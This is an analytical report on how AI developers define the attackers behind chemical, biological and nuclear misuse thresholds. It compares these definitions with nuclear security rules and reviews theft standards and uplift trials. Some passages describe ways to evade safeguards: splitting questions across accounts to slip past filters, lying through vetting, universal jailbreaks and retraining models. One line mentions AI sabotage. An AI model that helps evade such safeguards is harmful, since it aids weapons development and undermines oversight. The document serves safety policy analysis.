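- **CB 1:** known medium-impact weapons spread to people of low and moderate skill. In the scenarios, "small cells" of such people succeed at complex laboratory work or make an otherwise weak attack more harmful.
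- **CB 2:** weapons as dangerous as known high-impact agents spread to highly skilled people, who work in a "well-resourced group".
- **CB 3:** highly skilled people develop a high-impact biological weapon with new capabilities. The model meaningfully speeds up the work of a "group with extensive resources".

Meta does not name a state in any of the five scenarios under these outcomes. The group with extensive resources could be a government programme or a rich private organisation. Meta expects to revise the framework as knowledge improves, "including related to state actors".

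Meta doesn't define low, moderate or high skill, but it gives some hints in its examples of the capabilities a model would need. For the small cells, these include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain things to a non-expert, so the cell's members presumably lack all of these. For the highly skilled groups, the model would contribute PhD-level knowledge of the specialities that a particular agent requires, so these attackers could be trained scientists from a neighbouring field.

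The type of attacker affects Meta's rating less than OpenAI's. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, so a model that helps only a well-funded group of scientists gets the same rating as one that helps an untrained group. Meta uses Critical mainly for models that could contribute while still in development. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps a novice create a known threat and Critical if it helps an expert create a new one.

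### Developers who name nobody

Zhang found no description of a CBRN attacker in the frameworks of Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia or xAI. None of the twelve developers in the survey is Chinese. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models' weights, have largely not published such descriptions. Zhang considers this the more worrying gap because a developer can't recall weights after release, so it has to think about possible attackers beforehand.

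A threshold doesn't need to specify an attacker if the model would do everything itself, as in OpenAI's case of production without human intervention. But a threshold based on helping people depends on who those people are, and if the framework doesn't specify them, the staff who design the tests will have to.

### The profiles side by side

The table gives the current chemical and biological profiles. Amazon's and Microsoft's date from February 2025, and Zhang still listed both documents as current in April 2026.

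| Developer and level | Domain | Attacker | Skill | Resources | Help the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Chemical, biological | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Not stated | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Chemical, biological | Team | Support from recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Millions of dollars, as an example | Take the specialist's place, from design to deployment |
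| OpenAI, High | Chemical, biological | "Novice" | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Meaningful help that enables the novice to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Chemical, biological | "Expert", or no skilled person | Not defined | Not stated | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete production of a biological threat alone |
| Google, tracked | CBRN | "Actors" | Not stated | Low to medium | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant harm |
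| Google, critical | CBRN | "Actors" | Not stated | Low to medium | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, CB 1 | Chemical, biological | Small cells | Low or moderate | Not stated | Contribute substantially to complex laboratory work or to a more harmful attack |
| Meta, CB 2 | Chemical, biological | Group | High | "Well-resourced" | Contribute substantially to producing a high-impact agent |
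| Meta, CB 3 | Biological | Group | High | "Extensive" | Meaningfully speed up development of a new agent |
| Microsoft, Medium | CBRN | Expert | PhD-level education in related fields | Not stated | Some assistance with a known threat |
| Microsoft, High | CBRN | Expert, or medium-skilled person | PhD-level, or STEM education | Not stated | Meaningful uplift with a new threat for the expert, or a known one for the other |
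| Microsoft, Critical | CBRN | Expert, or low-skilled person | PhD-level, or not defined | Not stated | Meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous new threat for the expert, or much lower barriers to a known one for the other |
| Amazon | CBRN | Non-expert | Not an expert in the subject | Not stated | Expert-level instruction that enables reliable production and deployment |
| Frontier Model Forum, common threshold | Biological | Individuals or groups | Limited scientific expertise | Not stated | Significantly enable them to obtain, produce or deploy a threat |

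Of the developers in the table, only Anthropic specifies an amount of money for its attacker. Magic, which isn't in the table, specifies one for cyber attacks. Zhang quotes Magic's description of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon set thresholds that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta limit theirs to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta argues that the main obstacle to developing nuclear weapons is access to materials, which a model can't provide.

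### The same words for different people

Developers would describe a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry and no further training in different ways. Anthropic would say the person has a basic technical background, OpenAI would call them a novice, Amazon a non-expert and Microsoft a medium-skilled actor. These differences can lead to different ratings as models improve. If a model could guide this person to a known chemical weapon, but couldn't do the same for someone who never studied science, both OpenAI and Microsoft would rate it High. A model that could guide both people would be Critical at Microsoft but could remain High at OpenAI.

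"Low-skilled" has at least two meanings. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for the people in its common threshold, who have limited scientific expertise, and treats thresholds about STEM graduates as versions of that threshold. Microsoft places STEM graduates one step higher and uses the term only for people with less training.

The meaning of "expert" varies even more. For Microsoft, an expert has a PhD-level education in a related field. The Forum's nearest equivalent, a "high-skilled" attacker, has that level of education in the relevant field itself. The team in Anthropic's threshold already has support from people with recent PhDs, but needs the model because it lacks one of the few hundred leading specialists. Some of Microsoft's experts would therefore be among the people Anthropic expects the model to help, rather than those whose knowledge it would replace. OpenAI does not define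 "expert", so its experts could belong to either group.

Descriptions of attackers' money are the least exact. The Frontier Model Forum mentions "moderately-resourced state programs" and Google "medium resourced" actors, but neither gives an amount. According to Zhang, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons still gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example in April 2026. The current text instead gives a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars. Google applies "well-resourced" to state hackers, whose budgets can be far larger. The texts support only the conclusion that a moderately resourced group has more money than a lone individual and less than a major state programme.

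If two developers both reported that their models gave experts no meaningful uplift, one could mean recent PhD graduates and the other could mean the world's leading weapons specialists.

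## What the attacker profiles leave out

The table compares developers' chemical and biological profiles with the public NRC rule, feature by feature.

| Feature | Public NRC rule | Developers' profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Individuals, one group or several; the figure is secret | Vague: "individuals or groups", "small cells", "team" |
| Intent | Sabotage or theft, with a willingness to kill or die | Vague: a wish to cause harm, of unstated strength |
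| Money | Not stated | An example from Anthropic for one threshold; vague at Google and Meta |
| Time | Not stated | Absent |
| Equipment | Weapons, vehicles and explosives | Absent |
| Inside help | Active or passive | Absent |
| Tactics | A list of ways to attack | Vague: brief scenarios at Meta, little elsewhere |
| Limit of the company's responsibility | Enemies of the state, and forces too strong for private guards | Absent |
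| Duty to show that the defence holds | A legal duty, with mock attacks | Vague: company policy, with no set pass mark |

The NRC doesn't publicly specify its attackers' budget or preparation time either. It has less need to, because it lists what they already have, such as automatic weapons and military skills. Developers that omit budget and preparation time also omit equipment.

### Numbers and intent

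A nuclear operator has to know the number of attackers to decide how many guards to hire. An AI developer has less use for an exact figure but still needs to know whether to expect one person or a team, and "individuals or groups" could mean one person or fifty. A team can divide up laboratory work that none of its members could do alone. It can also spread its questions across several accounts, so that each conversation looks more innocent to an automated filter.

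Every profile assumes that the attacker wants to cause harm, but none describes how determined the attacker is. Safeguards that stop someone who gives up after a day of refusals may not stop someone who will spend months posing as a vaccine researcher. Guards at a reactor can treat anyone who cuts through the fence as hostile, but an AI developer can't treat everyone who asks about viruses that way, because students and doctors ask about them too. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its filters under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so a patient attacker might lie to get through the vetting instead.

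### Money, time and equipment

An attacker's money can pay for more use of the model as well as for staff and laboratories. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more. If the same is true in biology, a rich attacker could get more help from a model than a poor attacker with the same training.

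The attacker's timetable matters because developers rely partly on repairing their safeguards after someone breaks them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, required the company to show that it would find and fix such breaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Whether a repair is prompt enough depends on how long the attacker takes to prepare. Zhang uses a study of American terrorism cases in which a quarter of the plots with usable dates took up to 20 days to prepare, and another quarter took 286 days or more. A repair within a month would come too late for many plots in the first group but could interrupt most in the second. These cases are only a rough guide to chemical and biological plots.

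Equipment is the most serious of the three omissions. A model can explain a procedure but can't supply a laboratory, so the same answer may be useless to a graduate working in a kitchen but decisive for one with access to a university laboratory. Meta says it considers access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories, but it doesn't say how much access it assumes attackers have.

### Inside help and tactics

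The chemical and biological profiles omit at least three equivalents of the insider at a nuclear plant, who might open a door or pass on a floor plan. These are an employee of the AI developer, a vetted customer whom the developer has exempted from some filters, and a scientist who gives an attacker materials or laboratory time.

Anthropic addresses its own employees at a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that even malicious staff with the most access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It points out that developers may restrict their internal tools less than their public products. The same reasoning applies to any model that could help make a weapon, whether or not it can automate research.

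The lack of published tactics is easier to defend. A list of promising routes to a weapon would help attackers, and the NRC keeps the details of its design basis threat secret. Developers also know more than they publish. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required the company to map the most likely and most harmful combinations of attacker, route, technical obstacle and type of harm. But cleared staff at a nuclear plant can see the NRC's details, and outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a developer has overlooked a route.

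Techniques for getting past a model's safeguards are less sensitive, and a few developers name them. According to Zhang, G42 mentions prompt engineering, retraining the model and connecting it to other tools.

### Responsibility and proof

The NRC tells nuclear plant operators which attackers they need not defeat, and police and soldiers can help a plant under attack. AI developers don't specify which attackers they need not stop from misusing their models, and if they did, it isn't obvious who would stop those attackers instead. For example, if a government weapons programme used a chatbot under false names, the developer might be the only party outside the programme with a record of the conversations.

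As a step towards sharing the work with governments, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early. This may help governments prepare, but it doesn't oblige them to act.

The duty to show that a defence works has weakened. In 2025 Anthropic had to use testers playing the attackers to show that people "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It declined to set the number of hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, so the result depended almost entirely on what its staff considered realistic. The current version of its policy asks for a "strong argument", and only as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it, though it promises to keep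 its protections at least as strong as they are now. This weakening matters at least as much as any attribute missing from the profiles, because a detailed description of an attacker achieves little if nobody has to defeat that attacker.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's master's project proposes a fuller way to describe the people who might misuse a model. Zhang rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

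| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Uses ordinary AI products; runs own copy of a model; builds tools around models; alters model weights; achieves what experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow instructions; has some specific expertise; works and solves problems independently; has complete mastery |
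| Organisation | One to four people; about 4 to 12 with an informal leader; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources; restricted resources that belong to someone else; own purpose-built facilities; large, sustained facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
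| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Several of the scales are based on records of real attackers. The tiers for organisation draw on a study of 254 cases from a terrorism database. For the money scale, Zhang used research on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. The team with millions of dollars in Anthropic's example would be richer than any of these attackers.

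The attributes also show how little developers have specified. Even Anthropic's profile for novel weapons covers only knowledge, money and, loosely, organisation. None of the chemical and biological descriptions in Zhang's survey specifies how much time or what equipment the attacker has.

One of Zhang's two completed profiles is a "radicalized graduate researcher". This person has graduate-level training in microbiology, works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and pursues the plan for one to six months. OpenAI's word "expert" might cover the same person, but it does not specify the laboratory access, money or time.

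The tiers are not easy to apply, and some of Zhang's own ratings do not match the written descriptions. Zhang writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but places the researcher in the second. The other example, a small criminal hacking group, is described as having "intermediate" skill with AI but rated "advanced". Zhang was the only person to judge the quality of the taxonomy, and reports no test of whether two people would rate the same attacker alike.

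Even a correctly completed profile would fill only some of the gaps. Zhang deliberately describes what attackers can do, not who they are, so the profile omits motive. It also omits tactics, any limit on the developer's responsibility and any duty to defeat the attacker. It covers help from insiders only as access to someone else's restricted resources.

### Two past attackers

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, shows how the profiles fit a real attacker. The group had chemists and biologists with graduate training and had built its own production plant. Zhang estimates that the sarin programme cost about $69 million in today's money, which is far into the top tier.

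Aum fits these attacker profiles badly. Its chemists knew too much to be OpenAI's "novices", and as experts they wouldn't match OpenAI's Critical level because sarin was a known weapon. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and its higher one concerns a team with funding like Aum's but a novel weapon. Google's "low to medium resourced actors" probably excludes a group that could spend $69 million. Meta's "well-resourced group" of highly skilled people comes closest, if sarin counts as a high-impact agent. Aum's chemists would fall under Microsoft's Medium or High level, depending on whether they counted as experts.

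The mismatch would matter most for a model that could help trained scientists past a technical obstacle but couldn't yet guide a novice. Such a model could stay below the thresholds at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Aum faced that kind of obstacle, since it also tried to make biological weapons and failed despite its money and scientists. Once a model could help a novice make the same weapon, the developer would have to add safeguards, which would apply to groups like Aum too.

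The second case is the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001, which killed five people. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 without facing trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

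According to the official account, the attacker was a leading expert who used a known agent and an employer's laboratory. Microsoft's Medium level, for experts who want help with a known threat, fits this person best. OpenAI's lowest tier would include a model that gave such a person minor help. Google's profile fits if "resources" means private money, but perhaps not if the word also covers the laboratory. Zhang's graduate researcher is similar in most respects, though less experienced.

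This second mismatch is less worrying than Aum's. An expert who already has the skill, the material and the equipment would gain little from a model, so a threshold that measures uplift can reasonably leave that person out. But the case shows why a profile should include inside access, because a less skilled person with access to the same laboratory could gain much more from a model.

### The attacker who steals the model

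Developers and researchers have described the thief of model weights far more fully than the person who misuses a model. The five classes of attacker that Google refers to come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which combines attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target into a single scale. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights or help steal them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and military takeover. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. These scores informed five security levels, each describing the protection needed against the corresponding class. Eight of the methods, for example, were probably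 out of reach for the three weakest classes but not for the stronger ones, so a company needs defences against those methods only if it expects attackers that strong.

RAND scored the chance that a single operation would succeed. It noted that the overall chance is higher if attackers make many attempts, but didn't estimate how many they would make. The experts disagreed more about the two strongest classes of attacker than about the others.

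In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out a draft standard for defending against the strongest class of attacker, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It covers Security Level 5, RAND's highest. They assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and state support. They intend the standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research.

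This description covers most of the features missing from the misuse profiles. The draft lists insiders, compromised suppliers and physical intrusion among the ways to attack. Staff would need the highest of five internal clearances to enter the most protected areas unescorted, and even then they couldn't go in alone. Thiergart and colleagues also ask how far a company can protect itself, and leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough or whether governments would have to help.

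The standard is not binding. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit effort that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The task force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of that level.

RAND doesn't tell companies which class they should defend against either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, applies the same five classes to the theft of research ideas and techniques. It describes the protection a company would need against a given attacker but explicitly leaves the choice of attacker to the company. RAND has therefore produced a scale that someone could use to set a DBT, but it hasn't set one.

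### The insiders Anthropic left out

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic required its "ASL-3" security protections to stop thieves including terrorist organisations, criminal hackers, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling one out. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack.

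Anthropic left out the strongest attackers, as the NRC does in limiting what operators must defeat, but for a different reason. The NRC leaves those attackers to the government, while Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic's reason covers only what the thieves themselves would do with the weights. A state that gained little from the weights could still pass them on, or lose them to someone who would gain more.

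The same version also narrowed the promise about employees. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The policy used "sophisticated" to describe access rather than skill, and applied it to any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore covered theft by employees only if they had no such access. The policy doesn't define these systems or specify how many employees could use them.

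Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Eight days later, it announced that it was activating the ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

In the changelog of its current policy, Anthropic argues that the chemical and biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than if someone steals the weights. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't significantly affect the risk. The standard also applied to models that could automate junior research work, but there the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft.

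One thief can create many users, which weakens the argument about large numbers. An employee who published the weights would give everyone a permanent copy without safeguards, whereas a developer can fix a jailbreak. Whether this makes insiders a large part of the risk depends on how many employees have access, how well the company monitors them and how likely any of them is to try. Anthropic gives no figures for these. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that addressing it deserved significant effort.

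Anthropic's policy no longer includes the list of thieves. For models that could help with known weapons, Anthropic now recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level.

### Why theft has the fuller description

Part of the explanation is that chemical and biological attacks are rare, which leaves few cases on which to base a misuse profile. By contrast, RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of its 38 attack methods, and security companies investigate computer break-ins every day.

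A security team describes a thief to work out how strong its defences must be, while a capability threshold describes an attacker mainly to help measure the model. The attacker's academic degree can seem like enough detail for that measurement, but the staff who build the model's safeguards also need to know how long the attacker will persist, how many accounts to expect and who might help from inside.

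Anthropic has described whom its misuse protections guard against in two different ways. When it activated ASL-3, it said its protections against both misuse and theft were suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". In 2026, it said the misuse protections were mainly concerned with people who have "relatively modest resources and expertise". The first phrase may refer to people who attack the safeguards and the second to people who would benefit from the model, but Anthropic had published a list of groups only for theft.

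Developers' self-interest may also help explain these omissions. A developer that loses its weights loses one of its most valuable assets, and RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. When a customer misuses a model, most of the harm falls on other people. RAND also excluded misuse through a developer's ordinary products from its study, so its five attacker classes don't cover a paying customer who wants help with a virus.

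Secrecy is a weaker explanation for these omissions. Developers have good reason not to publish routes to a weapon, but stating how many people, how much money and how many months an attacker is assumed to have would reveal almost nothing. Thiergart and colleagues published rough figures for all three when they described state-backed thieves.

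## How an attacker profile is turned into a test

Developers have to decide who counts as "a novice" before they can measure whether a model helps one. They can then run an uplift trial, in which they recruit volunteers who fit the description, give some the model and the others only ordinary tools, set everyone the same task and compare the results.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and a partner, Nemesys Insights, turned "non-subject matter expert", the phrase in Amazon's threshold, into rules for recruiting volunteers. For the chemical part of their trial, volunteers needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in any of these subjects. The rules therefore excluded chemistry graduates as too skilled, although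 they clearly fit the profile in Anthropic's lower threshold.

### Three methods and the attackers they assume

The cheapest method is to put questions to the model automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, written by virologists with PhD-level training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on this test, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Nobody plays the attacker, but because the questions are worded technically, the test implicitly represents an attacker who knows what to ask and can use the answer. A beginner may be unable to do either. Zhang points out in the master's project on attacker profiles that counting one success in five tries suits an attacker with a different budget and timetable from counting one in a hundred.

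In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists test Claude Mythos Preview this way, according to the system card, or safety report, published with the model in April 2026. They rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

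These testers are experts, yet Anthropic uses their ratings for both of its thresholds. It treats a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the panel. Anthropic reasons that a model can't give beginners enough help to make known weapons unless it can offer the guidance of a typical expert. But that guidance isn't enough on its own. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't know how tended to carry the errors forward.

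Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely because they measure what a person and a model achieve together. They rest on the assumption that attackers resemble the volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum considers these trials well suited to showing whether a model can help non-experts solve practical problems. It considers red-teaming well suited to showing whether a model can generate or judge ideas for a weapon, and it advises developers not to base decisions on a single test.

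### Novices in the laboratory and at a desk

The largest public laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

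Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. In that analysis, AI appeared to multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

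An elevenfold rise, as in Righetti's hypothetical threshold, is far outside both ranges. This is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not quickly turn beginners into people who could make a virus. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Many volunteers used the models poorly. For instance, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

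The effect was much larger in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten had no science background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one task under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

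The models alone often outscored the novice volunteers who used them, so some of them would probably have done better by copying the model's answer. A more practised attacker might get more out of the same model.

Participants in one trial had to give correct answers, while those in the other had to keep cells alive and assemble DNA without errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately. Separate measurements matter for thresholds about helping someone "make" or "create" a weapon, because a fourfold gain in correct answers may produce a much smaller gain in finished weapons.

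### Attack plans on paper

Amazon's trial covered more of an attack, but only through written plans. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 volunteers to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

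The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the model made a statistically significant difference of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Requiring both kinds of improvement makes a false alarm less likely, but an attacker needs only one. In the chemical scenario, the model improved some non-scientific parts of existing plans without improving the science, and this didn't count. The revision test also had no control group that spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

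Gupta and colleagues also had experts estimate how likely each plan was to succeed, and compared the averages with the success rate of known past attempts. They did not use the historical record to estimate how often anyone would attack.

### Experts and teams

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult known virus. They had 16 hours. Six used only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked the protocols for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

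The group with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the group with Opus 4.6, and its protocols were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Anthropic had defined a notable result as fewer than 1.8. The best protocol still contained two fatal mistakes. In an earlier trial, a group using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. That group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain why it did better than the Opus 4.6 group, but with ten people in each group the difference could also be chance.

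Anthropic used this trial as evidence about known weapons, although the volunteers were much better qualified than the people described in the company's threshold. A typical science graduate would probably fail if the volunteers did, but might fail even if they succeeded.

In a second trial, on novel weapons, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, again with up to 16 hours each. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan had been both credible and substantially better because of the model, but none was. However, the threshold concerned teams, and the trial tested individuals for at most the equivalent of two working days.

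An exercise with Mythos 5.1 came closer to testing a team. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using AI. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, a harmless task that requires similar skills. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

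This suggests that the model can make up for much of a missing speciality. The result is weaker evidence about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, because the comparison was with specialists with PhDs, not world-leading ones, and no team worked without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because the model had few new ideas, judged plans poorly and made mistakes that took expertise to notice.

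How a developer interprets a threshold can matter as much as the test results. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, many models already gave well-placed attackers "significant help" by making them more productive. It instead looked for something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and has since rewritten the threshold to match. In June, Anthropic said that another model, Claude Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below the threshold.

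An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but criticised the evidence. Anthropic relied heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers.

### How far volunteers resemble attackers

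Volunteers lack an attacker's motive. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. Amazon's volunteers read a page about the imaginary attacker's life and how he became radicalised. This might help a student guess the attacker's choices, but it wouldn't make the student as persistent. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Some real plotters also give up, but perhaps at a different rate.

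Test participants also have less time than the assumed attacker. The laboratory trial, the longest of these tests, gave each person 156 hours and banned study at home. In its threshold for known weapons, as the Frontier Model Forum reprinted it in May 2025, Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. A year of full-time work is more than ten times as long as the laboratory trial.

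A test can also make equipment easier to get than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain it without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues gave volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, although the volunteers had to work out which materials they needed. Amazon's volunteers had to plan within an imaginary budget of $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. No trial gave a team the millions of dollars in Anthropic's example.

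The trials mostly tested people working alone, apart from the pairs in Anthropic's crop exercise. The laboratory volunteers couldn't email a friend or post a question on a forum. An uplift figure for individuals can't be applied to groups that pool their skills, or to states. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that even a modest gain could matter more in the hands of a state.

Ethical limits also prevent researchers from testing how far someone would go in breaking rules, because volunteers can't steal materials, lie to real suppliers or carry out their plans. Amazon's graders had to estimate the chance that security forces would stop the plot at each stage. In the laboratory trial and Anthropic's trials, researchers also switched off some or all of the models' safeguards, which removed an obstacle that an ordinary user would face.

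Free materials and missing safeguards make the test attacker stronger than many real ones, but short deadlines and a ban on outside help have the opposite effect. None of the trials measured the size of these effects, so developers can't simply correct for them.

### Moving the baseline

The choice of baseline can also change whether a model is judged to provide "significant" uplift. Suppose 18% of novices can complete a dangerous task with a new model. The table shows the uplift against three baselines, using invented figures and two possible definitions of "significant".

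| Baseline | Success with baseline tools | Uplift from the new model | Adds at least 10 points? | At least doubles success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 13 points, or 3.6 times | Yes | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 9% | 9 points, or 2 times | No | Yes |
| Other current models | 16% | 2 points, or 1.1 times | No | No |

The model and the novices are the same in every row. With a ten-point rule, the model would reach the threshold under OpenAI's baseline of 2021 but not under Anthropic's example of 2023. With a doubling rule, it would reach the threshold under both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for such studies, partly because the word doesn't specify the design or the quantity researchers are estimating.

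The baseline in the first row shows how much more dangerous novices have become since 2021, and the one in the last row shows how much danger a developer could prevent by withholding this one model. Nuclear regulators don't have to choose a baseline, because the design basis threat describes everything the attackers can do, whatever tools helped them learn it.

A past baseline is also hard to reproduce. Researchers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, so they block AI on today's internet, which includes material published since then. If that material helps the comparison group, the measured uplift will be smaller than it would be against 2021 tools. Anthropic's protocol trial may instead overstate uplift, because its control group had the internet but not the AI models of 2023.

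### Testing what the strongest user could extract

Developers can reply that they don't need perfect stand-ins if they measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. OpenAI, as quoted by Zhang, says it aims to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", where elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities. Microsoft also wants testers to allow for the resources attackers would have. In its automated tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model extra tools, included a version without safeguards and reported the highest score from any version.

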